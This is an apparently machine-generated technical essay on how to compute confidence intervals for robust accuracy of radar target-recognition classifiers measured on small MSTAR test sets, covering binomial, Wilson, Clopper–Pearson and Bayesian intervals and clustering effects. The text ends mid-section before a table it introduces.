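# Statistical uncertainty of robust accuracy estimates from small military test sets

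## Robust accuracy and the military test sets it is measured on

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software identifies the type of vehicle or other object in a sensor image. Much of the public research on it uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image of the ground from radar echoes gathered along a flight path. ATR models built on neural networks can fail badly when an opponent makes small, deliberate changes to the image. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of how well a model withstands such changes, is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. Papers report this figure to a tenth or even a hundredth of a percentage point, but they usually measure it on at most a few thousand radar images of about ten vehicles, taken at two American military bases in the mid-1990s. The figure's reliability depends on how those images were collected.

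### Radar images, angles and chips

A SAR sensor on an aircraft or satellite sends radar pulses towards the ground, and a computer turns the timing and strength of the echoes into a greyscale image in which stronger echoes appear brighter. Darkness and cloud hardly affect the image, which is much of SAR's military appeal, but the images are hard to read. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* that a human analyst may need months of training and years of practice to tell military vehicles apart in SAR images.

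Part of the trouble is that a vehicle's appearance in a radar image changes with radar frequency, resolution and viewing angle (Fein-Ashley, Ye and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition*). Two angles describe the view. The depression angle is how steeply the radar points down from the horizontal. The azimuth is the direction around the vehicle, from 0° to 360°, from which the radar views it. A steeper depression angle shortens the radar shadow. On flat ground, a vehicle two metres high casts a shadow of about 7.5 metres at 15°, 6.5 metres at 17° and 3.5 metres at 30°.

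Classifiers seldom work on whole scenes. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a processing chain in which a full image may cover a square kilometre or more. A first program finds the spots that might hold a target and cuts out a small image around each one, called a chip, which covers perhaps a few hundred square metres. In the tests discussed here, every chip contains a vehicle, and the classifier only has to choose among the types it has learned.

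### Clean and robust accuracy

Take a test set of *n* chips. Write $x_i$ for a chip, $y_i$ for the true vehicle type, $f$ for the model, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered chips that the model gets right:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed so that the model gives a wrong answer. Adversarial training is the common defence: developers attack the training images and teach the model to classify the altered versions correctly as well. If $\delta_i$ is the change that a given attack makes to chip *i*, then

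$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i], \qquad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ in every pixel.}$$

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of robust SAR classifiers for small hardware, sets it at 8/255, so no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. *FACTUAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which has a co-author at the US Army's research laboratory, uses the same budget. An opponent on the ground can hardly edit image pixels aboard the other side's aircraft, so Wang and colleagues also simulate reflectors fixed to the vehicle. The budget for that attack includes the number of reflectors, set at three, all within the target's region of the image.

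A robust accuracy is therefore incomplete without its attack and budget. Wang and colleagues report 94.4% for their defence when they pool the chips altered by both kinds of attack, and 89.6% in a separate comparison that uses pixel changes alone. Pooling is also a more lenient test than the formula above might suggest. A chip classified correctly under one attack but not the other counts as half correct in the pool, even though an opponent who can choose between the attacks needs only one to work.

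Robust accuracy divides by all *n* chips, including those the model misclassified before any attack. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a network with plain adversarial training scores 60.47% on both clean and attacked chips. Counting only the chips it classified correctly before the attack could give a score of 100%, even though the network misclassifies four vehicles in ten. Some papers, including *FACTUAL*, count a chip if the model classifies the attacked version correctly, whether or not it classified the clean version correctly. This seldom matters much, because an attack designed to cause errors rarely corrects one. When both versions must be classified correctly, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

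### How MSTAR came about and what it contains

Most of these scores are measured on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the defence research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratory produced the set in two collection campaigns, each with its own vehicles. The first took place in September 1995 at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, and the second in November 1996 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Both used the same Sandia radar, with a resolution of one foot. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target chips in the public release, but the chips show only 23 physical objects, one of which is a geometric test shape.

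The standard test, which researchers call the standard operating condition, uses a small part of this data. Developers train on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on chips taken at 15°. The common version has ten classes, with 2,747 chips for training and 2,425 for testing. The counts that Wise and colleagues give for each serial number add up to both totals if the BMP2 class uses only vehicle 9563 and the T72 class only vehicle 132. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) lists the same two vehicles for its standard test.

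| Class | Kind of vehicle | Serial number | Training chips (17°) | Test chips (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | Self-propelled howitzer | B01 | 299 | 274 |
| BMP2 | Infantry fighting vehicle | 9563 | 233 | 195 |
| BRDM2 | Armoured scout car | E71 | 298 | 274 |
| BTR60 | Armoured personnel carrier | K10YT7532 | 256 | 195 |
| BTR70 | Armoured personnel carrier | C71 | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | Bulldozer | 92V13015 | 299 | 274 |
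| T62 | Main battle tank | A51 | 299 | 273 |
| T72 | Main battle tank | 132 | 232 | 196 |
| ZIL131 | Truck | E12 | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU23-4 | Self-propelled anti-aircraft gun | D08 | 299 | 274 |
| Total | | 10 vehicles | 2,747 | 2,425 |

Each class has between 195 and 274 test chips, all of the same vehicle. The "T62" chips, for example, all show tank A51, imaged from all around at steps of a degree or two.

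Tank A51 is in the training set as well. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) notes that the standard test images show vehicles with the same serial numbers as the training images. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, add that the vehicles have the same configuration, stand in the same places, and appear at almost the same azimuths in both sets. Nearly every test chip therefore has a close match in the training set, taken with the radar looking down two degrees more steeply. Models routinely reach clean accuracy near 99% under these conditions, helped by the ground around the vehicle.

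In a test set of 2,425 chips, one chip changes accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) lists a gain of that size, averaged over three runs, as the smallest from a change to its network. The altered network therefore classified about one more chip correctly per run. One chip changes the accuracy for a single class by about half a point.

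### Two test sets under one name

Some papers describe the same standard test, with the same ten classes and two angles, but give 3,671 training chips and 3,203 test chips. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) is one example, while *ARMOR* calls the smaller version, with 2,425 test chips, the standard benchmark. The larger version adds four vehicles: BMP2 numbers 9566 and C21, with 196 test chips each, and T72 numbers 812 and S7, with 195 and 191. Together they add 778 test chips and 924 training chips, which accounts for the difference in both sets.

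The extra chips also change the mix of classes. BMP2 and T72 together supply 16% of the chips in the smaller version and 36% in the larger one, so overall accuracy depends much more on these two classes in the larger version. A model that got 80% of BMP2 and T72 chips right under attack and 98% of all the others would score 95.1% on the smaller version and 91.4% on the larger. A reader who compares two papers' robust accuracies without checking the chip counts could mistake this gap for a difference between defences.

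Other versions of the MSTAR test set are also in use. Ramirez and colleagues test on 2,778 chips in eleven classes, including the geometric test shape, and their BMP2 and T72 are serial numbers C21 and A64. *FACTUAL* trains on 27,000 images, but these are crops of the original chips and add no new vehicles. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) tests a defence on 50 randomly chosen MSTAR chips per class, 500 in all, so a single chip changes a class score by two percentage points. Identifying the test set behind a score requires the serial numbers and chip counts, because the name "MSTAR" covers several test sets.

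### Why the sets stay small

The obvious remedy is to collect more images, but this is difficult for military vehicles. Flying a radar over the targets costs far more than taking photographs. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article from the US defence research community, gives that cost as the most likely reason why the field still relied on MSTAR more than twenty years after its release. The MSTAR images were collected thirty years ago. Laboratories also cannot buy a foreign army's newest tank, and Camus and colleagues even call adequate collection impossible in a defence setting, because the vehicle or the radar may not be available. According to Fein-Ashley and colleagues, owners seldom release SAR data because it is sensitive and difficult to acquire.

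These limits combine in SAMPLE, which pairs simulated chips with measured ones. The measured chips come from MSTAR, so SAMPLE involved no flights over new vehicles. The public portion has 539 test pairs and covers only azimuths from 10° to 80°. Only US government employees and contractors can obtain the whole set.

SAR datasets can be large when the targets are ordinary cars and trucks. ATRNet-STAR, a recent public collection, has about 97,000 chips of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene (Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*). It is useful for studying how models behave when conditions change, but it cannot provide more test images of military vehicles such as the T-62.

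### What the score is meant to predict

Nobody buys or studies a recognition system in order to know how it does on tank A51 in the mid-1990s. The score stands in for performance somewhere else, and there are several candidates for "somewhere else". In order of distance from the test set they are:

1. new images of the same vehicles, at the same site and with the same sensor;
2. other vehicles of the same type;
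3. other sites, seasons and sensors.

The standard MSTAR test gives fairly direct evidence of accuracy on new images of the same vehicles, because the training and test images differ by two degrees in depression angle and little else.

Recognizing other vehicles of the same type is harder in radar images than in photographs. Individual T72s in MSTAR differ in their fuel barrels, side skirts and reactive armour, and Camus and colleagues warn that a small difference in geometry can change a radar signature a lot. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, for example, tests for this separately, using BMP2 and T72 vehicles that have no chips in its training set. But the public release of MSTAR has three BMP2s, eleven T72s and only one vehicle of each of the other eight types, so no analysis of MSTAR can show how a model would do on a second vehicle of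 those eight types, with or without an attack.

MSTAR provides even less evidence about other sites and sensors. Both campaigns used the same radar, and the two sites do not help much because no vehicle type in Ramirez and colleagues' table comes from both. The BMP2, BTR60 and BTR70 come from Redstone and everything else from Eglin, which they suspect skews their own results. Using ATRNet-STAR, Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes and measured 96.8% clean accuracy on held-out chips from those scenes, but only 22.8% on chips from three cluttered scenes that the network had not seen. The vehicles were civilian and the change of scene was deliberately severe, so the size of the drop does not carry over to MSTAR, though the direction probably does. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so no defence could have kept that network above 22.8% in the new scenes.

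The people who built MSTAR knew this. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, described the variations expected on a battlefield, including partly hidden targets, turned turrets, added equipment and differences between vehicles of one type. Pierson and Ross (2000), in *Atomatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory*, judged that performance in practice is "extraordinarily difficult to estimate" because the range of possible conditions is so large. Accuracy on the standard test remained the headline number, presumably because the test is easy to run and other papers report it.

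### What a confidence interval means

Even for new images of the same vehicles, a score is only an estimate, because other images would have given a somewhat different one. A confidence interval is a range around the score that allows for this variation. If a model correctly classifies 448 of 500 attacked chips (89.6%), the usual calculation, which treats the chips as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 92%. With the same score on 2,425 chips, the interval narrows to about 88% to 91%.

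The 95% means that if testers repeatedly drew a fresh set of 500 chips from the same source and computed a range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the model's true robust accuracy for that source. The tester cannot tell whether any one range contains it. Many people read the interval as a 95% chance that the true value lies inside. Strictly, that requires an extra assumption about which values were plausible beforehand, though in practice this reading does little harm. It is a worse mistake to expect 95% of future test scores to fall inside the range, because each future score has its own sampling error and repeat scores therefore scatter more widely than the range suggests.

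What an interval covers depends on the source of the test chips. The 500 chips in *Semantic Smoothing* are a random draw from MSTAR, so an interval around a score on them estimates the model's score on the MSTAR chips they were drawn from, with each class weighted equally. The full test set of 2,425 chips contains every 15° chip of ten vehicles, so it isn't a random sample of a larger existing set. An interval computed from it applies only to a hypothetical source, such as further passes of the same radar over the same vehicles on the same ground. The interval also treats the attack as fixed, so it doesn't account for how much a stronger attack might lower accuracy. Another thousand chips of A51, a T-62 tank, would narrow the interval but leave the model's accuracy on a different T-62 as uncertain as before.

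## Computing the interval when images are treated as independent

Computing an interval for robust accuracy requires two whole numbers, the number of test chips *n* and the number *k* that the model classified correctly both before and after the attack. The score is $\hat p = k/n$, so readers can usually recover *k* by multiplying the reported percentage by *n*. Because *n* counts distinct chips, it remains 500 when the same 500 chips are attacked in two ways, even though there are 1,000 results.

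Researchers seldom report the interval. Kerekes (2008), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Confidence Intervals and Regions*, complained that papers on target detection in radar and other remote-sensing images nearly always presented their rates as precise values, even when the rates came from only one or two images. The omission is also common outside remote sensing. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks in which only 16% reported any statistics.

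### The binomial model

Hold the model and the attack fixed, and suppose that a tester draws chips at random from a very large source. Let *p* be the share of that source that the model would classify correctly under the attack. Each draw then succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the other draws. With three chips, the chance of the sequence right, right, wrong is $p \cdot p \cdot (1-p)$. Two right answers can fall in three different orders, so the chance of exactly two right answers is $3p^2(1-p)$. For *k* right answers out of *n* the same reasoning gives

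$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the possible orders. This is the binomial distribution. The score $k/n$ has mean *p*, and its typical distance from *p*, the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of chips halves the standard error. If the true robust accuracy is 80%, the standard error falls from 5.7 percentage points with 50 chips to 2.8 points with 200.

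Chips can vary in difficulty, because a random draw mixes easy and hard ones in the proportions of the source, and *p* is the average. But the result on one chip must not help predict the result on another. Chips of one vehicle taken a degree or two apart probably violate this, which makes the real uncertainty larger than the formulas below give.

### Four intervals

The textbook interval relies on the fact that the score follows a bell curve when *n* is large. It takes the observed score and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre:

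$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Statisticians call this the normal-approximation or Wald interval. For 40 correct chips out of 50, it runs from 68.9% to 91.1%. Its weakness is that the formula uses the observed score in place of the unknown *p* under the square root, so any error in the score also makes the standard error wrong.

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids that substitution. It goes through the candidate values of *p* and keeps those that the data do not contradict, working out the standard error afresh for each. Take 40 out of 50 again. If *p* were 70%, the standard error would be 6.5 points and the observed 80% would lie 1.5 standard errors away, so 70% stays in. If *p* were 65%, the distance would be 2.2 standard errors, so 65% drops out. The limits are the two values at which the distance is exactly $z = 1.96$:

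$$(\hat p - p)^2 = z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

This is a quadratic equation in *p*, and its solutions are

$$p = \frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}.$$

For 40 right answers out of 50, the interval runs from 67.0% to 88.8%. Its centre is 77.9% rather than 80%, about where it would be if the tester had added two right and two wrong answers to the data. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, turned this into a method for hand calculation that adds those four answers and then uses the textbook formula. With 42 out of 54, the method gives 66.7% to 88.9%.

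The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. Its lower limit is the value of *p* at which *k* or more correct chips would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the value at which *k* or fewer would. Software computes both limits as quantiles of the beta distribution. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Because *k* must be a whole number, the method can't achieve exactly 95% and exceeds it, often by a lot in small samples, which makes the interval wider. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on the guarantee.

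A Bayesian interval starts from a distribution that says how plausible each value of *p* was before the test. The simplest choice, a uniform prior, treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Multiplying it by the binomial probability of the observed *k*, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives

$$f(p \mid k) = (n+1)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k},$$

which is the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. Cutting 2.5% off each end leaves the usual 95% interval, and the prior supplies the extra assumption needed to read it as a 95% chance. The uniform prior has little influence. It shifts the average of the distribution to $(k+1)/(n+2)$, as one extra right answer and one extra wrong one would.

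Timothy Ross of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed this Bayesian approach for target recognition in 2001. His *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics* (Ross, 2001) estimated that the inaccuracy of conventional intervals adds 10 to 15% to their width or to the number of test samples needed. *Accurate confidence intervals for binomial proportion and Poisson rate estimation* (Ross, 2003) gives a fuller account. By default, his software returns the shortest range that holds 95% of the probability, rather than the range that leaves equal probability in each tail. For 90 correct out of 100, the shortest range is 83.1% to 94.9%. Equal tails would give 82.5% to 94.4% from the same data and prior. The two ranges differ because the probability curve is skewed and the shortest range lies closer to its peak. Wilson gives 82.6% to 94.5%, Clopper–Pearson 82.4% to 95.1% and the textbook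 formula 84.1% to 95.9%.

To check his program, Ross drew true values at random, simulated a test for each, and counted how often the interval excluded the true value. This happened in 28,142 of 567,900 trials, or 4.96%, against a target of 5%. He estimated that, under conditions common in classifier testing, his shortest interval needs about 10% fewer samples than the Clopper–Pearson interval to reach the same width.

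### An observed 80% at five test sizes

The 95% intervals in this table are for a model that classifies 80% of the attacked chips correctly. The Bayesian column uses a uniform prior and equal tails.

| Chips | Correct | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 55.2–104.8% | 49.0–94.3% | 44.4–97.5% | 48.2–94.0% |
| 20 | 16 | 62.5–97.5% | 58.4–91.9% | 56.3–94.3% | 58.1–91.8% |
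| 50 | 40 | 68.9–91.1% | 67.0–88.8% | 66.3–90.0% | 66.9–88.7% |
| 200 | 160 | 74.5–85.5% | 73.9–85.0% | 73.8–85.3% | 73.9–84.9% |
| 500 | 400 | 76.5–83.5% | 76.3–83.3% | 76.2–83.4% | 76.3–83.3% |

With ten chips, the normal interval includes impossible accuracies above 100%, and its lower limit is about six points higher than Wilson's. By 200 chips, the four methods differ by less than a point at either end. From that size up, the choice of formula hardly matters for a score near 80%, but the interval can still be wide. A result of 80% is compatible with true values from 67% to 89% on 50 chips, and from 74% to 85% on 200.

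Sometimes only the lower limit matters, for instance when a contract requires a minimum robust accuracy. Ross's software also gives one-sided limits, which put the whole 5% risk on one side. For 40 out of 50, the one-sided Wilson limit is 69.3%, slightly higher than the 67.0% lower limit of the two-sided interval.

### Scores of 0% and 100%

The normal interval fails when the measured accuracy is 0% or 100%. If the model gets every chip wrong, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. Likewise, it shrinks to 100% if the model gets every chip right. An interval of zero width implies that the true accuracy is known exactly, which a handful of images cannot establish.

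Accuracies of 0% and 100% are common in robustness testing. A strong attack can reduce an undefended model's accuracy to zero, and models often classify every image in an easy class correctly. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) reports clean accuracies of exactly 100% for five of the ten MSTAR classes. If a model classifies all 195 chips in a class correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 100%.

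If a model classifies none of 50 attacked chips correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, and Clopper–Pearson gives the same upper limit to one decimal. A model with a true robust accuracy of 5% would score zero on 50 chips about 8% of the time. A tester who reports that an attack "reduces accuracy to 0%" on such a set has therefore not ruled out a true robust accuracy of 5%.

For 50 correct out of 50, the equal-tailed Bayesian interval runs from 93.0% to 99.95%. It leaves out the observed score of 100% because it excludes 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. Ross's shortest interval includes that score, running from 94.3% to 100%. Kerekes makes a similar adjustment to the exact limits when there are no detections, putting the whole 5% risk on the one remaining side.

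The normal interval becomes unreliable even before the score reaches 100%. With 50 chips, its upper limit exceeds 100% once 47 are correct. The problem can persist in a large test set. For 499 correct out of 500, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.6% with the normal interval and 1.1% with the Wilson interval.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. For a given *p* and *n*, they can calculate coverage exactly by adding up the binomial probabilities of every *k* whose interval contains *p*. Agresti and Coull did this for all values of *p* and averaged the results.

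| Chips | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

The normal interval's coverage is erratic, which averages do not show. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the true value is 0.5%, which might be the robust accuracy of a weak model under a strong attack. Coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. At either size, a test with no correct answers gives an interval of zero width, which misses the true value. With exactly one correct answer, the upper limit is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592, so the extra trial makes the interval miss in every test with one correct answer, about 15% of all tests. Brown and colleagues also show that the usual textbook conditions, such as requiring at least five expected successes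 and five expected failures, do not prevent this. Ross reached a similar view in work on classifier testing, and recommends the normal formula for 95% intervals only with at least 600 samples and scores between 20% and 80%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using normal-theory intervals for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals did so 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage at every size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some normal intervals extended above 100% and others had zero width.

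Their paper is about language models, but this simulation uses only independent right-or-wrong outcomes, so it applies equally to radar chips whose outcomes are also independent. Its result also agrees with the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated for 100 trials. The shortfall of two or three points is an average over accuracies near 50%, where the formula works well, and accuracies near 0% and 100%, where it can be badly wrong. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are fine with thousands of questions, but they recommend the alternatives anyway, since these are just as easy to compute and save the user from deciding when *n* is large enough.

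The bootstrap, a popular alternative in machine learning, can fail in the same way. It draws many artificial test sets from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their scores. If all 50 results are correct, every artificial test set is also all correct, so the interval again has zero width. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated samples of 10 to 250 with true values from 50% to 95% and found that the basic bootstrap and the normal interval performed worst. With high true values and fewer than 50 cases, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Arawjo likewise warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases and recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

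Wilson is therefore a sensible default, and SciPy, a free Python library, computes both it and Clopper–Pearson. However, Agresti and Coull found that Wilson's coverage drops to about 84% in two narrow zones, one very close to 0% and the other very close to 100%. With 100 chips the upper zone lies around 99.8%, and it moves closer to 100% as *n* grows. A recognition system with near-perfect clean accuracy could fall into it. When a decision depends on such a score, Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice because its guarantee holds for every true accuracy, which is worth the extra width. The Bayesian interval is most useful when the tester wants to state the probability that the true value exceeds some threshold.

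### The spread between classes

Papers often add a table of scores by class, because a single score for the whole test set doesn't show differences between vehicle types. Each class score needs its own interval, computed only from that class's chips. Suppose a test set has ten classes of 50 chips each, like the 500 MSTAR chips in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*. If the model classifies 375 of the 500 chips (75%) correctly under attack, the Wilson interval for the overall score is 71.0% to 78.6%. For a class with 38 of 50 correct, the interval is 62.6% to 85.7%, which is three times as wide.

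(The overall interval is slightly too wide when the tester has fixed the number of chips in each class, because the mix of classes can then no longer vary by chance. If five classes had a true accuracy of 95% and five of 55%, the standard error on 500 chips would be 1.7 points instead of the 1.9 that the binomial formula gives. The correction is small, and leaving it out errs on the safe side.)

Suppose the model has a true robust accuracy of 75% on each of the ten classes. The ten observed scores will still differ, because with 50 chips per class each score has a standard error of 6.1 points. The highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution are 3.08 standard errors apart on average, which here is about 19 points. The best class would typically score around 84% and the worst around 66%. About one time in twenty, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 27 points.

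If a paper tests 50 chips per class, the class it reports as weakest may therefore have scored lowest by chance. In the example, a fresh set of chips would put a different class at the bottom nine times out of ten. If a developer collected more training images of the class that scored lowest, its score would probably improve on the next test whether or not the images had helped, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

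Larger classes shrink the effect but do not remove it. With 240 chips per class, about the average in the standard MSTAR test, the measured accuracies of ten classes with a true accuracy of 90% would span about six points. Near 100%, it is easier to count errors. The clean scores in *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* range from 98.42% for the BTR60 to 100%, but the model made only 11 errors on 2,420 chips, and no class had more than four of them. If 11 errors fell at random across ten classes of equal size, some class would receive four or more nearly one time in five, so the table gives little reason to think that any of the ten types is harder than the rest.

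A simple calculation shows whether the classes differ by more than chance would explain. For each class *c*, take the distance of its score $\hat p_c$ from the overall score, square it, weight it by the number of chips $n_c$, and add up:

$$X^2 = \sum_c \frac{n_c(\hat p_c - \hat p)^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

With ten classes of equal true accuracy, this sum exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. The rule needs at least five or so expected errors per class, so it is unsuitable for scores near 100%. The real differences between classes can also be roughly estimated, because the squares of the standard deviations from chance and from real differences add. If ten class scores around 75% have a standard deviation of 8 points, and chance alone would produce 6.1, then the real differences have a standard deviation of about 5 points. That would be worth investigating, even though the class with the lowest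 score might not have the lowest true accuracy.

### Simultaneous intervals

When a table reports a 95% interval for each of ten classes, the chance that all ten intervals contain their true values is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The reader can't tell which intervals, if any, miss.

Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all of them contain their true values together 95% of the time. The Šidák method solves $c^{10} = 0.95$ for the confidence level *c* of each interval, which gives 99.49% and replaces 1.96 in the Wilson formula with 2.80. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% risk by ten, which gives nearly the same level, 99.5%, without assuming that the classes are independent. Arawjo uses the Šidák method when a user compares many systems at once.

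For a class with 33 out of 50 correct (66%), the ordinary Wilson interval runs from 52.2% to 77.6% and the simultaneous one from 46.3% to 81.4%. Both contain 75%. Which to use depends on when the tester chose the class. The ordinary interval is fine if the tester decided before the test to look at the T72, because the customer cares about tanks. But a tester who looked at ten scores and picked the lowest needs the simultaneous interval, because the lowest score is likely to be low partly by bad luck and the ordinary interval doesn't account for that selection.

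### Ross's three conditions

All of these formulas deal with one source of error, chance in which images were sampled. Ross calls this statistical uncertainty and attaches three conditions to it. The test images must be a random sample, the population they come from must be representative, and that population must be well separated from the training data. He adds, "In practice, we rarely meet any of these conditions, much less all three."

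The standard MSTAR test uses every available chip of ten vehicles that the model has already trained on, and it meets none of the three conditions. Drawing the test chips at random from MSTAR would meet only the first.

Ross still thinks the calculation is worth doing properly. When the conditions fail, he treats the interval as a lower bound on the total uncertainty, which is informative if the interval is already wide. Eight correct chips out of ten give a Wilson interval from 49% to 94%, so such a test settles very little, even before considering whether chips share vehicles or sites. With 2,425 chips and a score of 90%, the interval is only about a point either way, and most of the uncertainty comes from sources the formula leaves out.

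## Correcting the interval for correlated images

The 2,425 chips in the standard MSTAR test show only ten vehicles. The binomial formulas, including those behind Ross's intervals for target recognition, treat each chip as independent evidence. But a model that misclassifies a tank from one direction will probably also misclassify it when the view shifts by a degree, so the second chip adds little information. The interval should therefore be wider than the binomial one. How much wider depends on how strongly the results for the same vehicle are correlated and on how many vehicles the set contains. Beyond a certain point, adding more chips of the same vehicles hardly narrows the interval.

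### Why chips of one vehicle succeed or fail together

A tank in a radar image is largely a pattern of bright spots, where plates and corners reflect the pulse back to the sensor. When the radar moves a degree around the tank, most of the spots stay roughly where they were. For that reason, Shaya calls chips of one vehicle at neighbouring azimuths "near-duplicates" and does not split them at random between training and testing. An attacker computes a separate change for each chip, but two neighbouring chips show nearly the same picture and the model is the same, so the attack will tend to work on both or on neither.

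Other sources of correlation do not fade as the angle changes. All chips of tank A51 show the same fittings, damage and patch of ground. The shared ground matters because a network can learn to tell the classes apart partly by their backgrounds, which the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) ranks among the major flaws in MSTAR. Vehicles at one site share soil and vegetation, and vehicles imaged on one flight share the weather and the radar's calibration.

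A cluster is a group of images whose results tend to agree. Here the clusters are nested, with neighbouring chips inside vehicles, vehicles inside flights and flights inside campaigns. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) recommends clustering at the highest level whose groups are independent. In its example, each patient makes several visits, with several measurements at each. The patient is the cluster, and measurements from the same patient may be related in any way. For radar chips, the vehicle is the natural choice if the tester is willing to ignore what vehicles at one site have in common.

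### The design effect

Suppose a test set has *k* clusters of *m* chips each, so that $n = km$. Each chip scores 1 if the model classifies it correctly under attack and 0 if not, so each result has variance $p(1-p)$. Suppose also that any two results in the same cluster have correlation *r*, called the intraclass correlation, and that results in different clusters are uncorrelated. The value of *r* is 0 if results for chips of the same vehicle are no more alike than results for chips of different vehicles, and 1 if the model always classifies a vehicle's chips all correctly or all incorrectly.

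The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. There are *n* variances. Each chip also has $m-1$ partners in its own cluster, which gives $n(m-1)$ covariances of $r\,p(1-p)$ if each pair counts once in each order. Dividing the total by $n^2$ gives the variance of the score:

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr].$$

The fraction in front is the binomial variance. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies it. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent chips that would be equally informative:

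$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

The effective sample size is *n* when $r = 0$ and *k*, the number of vehicles, when $r = 1$. As the number of chips per vehicle grows, it approaches a ceiling of $k/r$. With ten vehicles and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the test set is equivalent to at most 200 independent images, however many chips there are of each vehicle.

If each vehicle has its own true robust accuracy, and chips of that vehicle are otherwise independent, the intraclass correlation *r* is also the variance of those true accuracies divided by $p(1-p)$. With an average of 75%, $r = 0.05$ means that the vehicles' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, so a typical vehicle's true accuracy might be anywhere from 65% to 85%.

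### A score of 75% on ten vehicles

The table is for a hypothetical model with a robust accuracy of 75% on the standard test, which has 2,425 chips, an average of 242.5 per vehicle. The values of *r* are assumptions chosen to show the range of outcomes.

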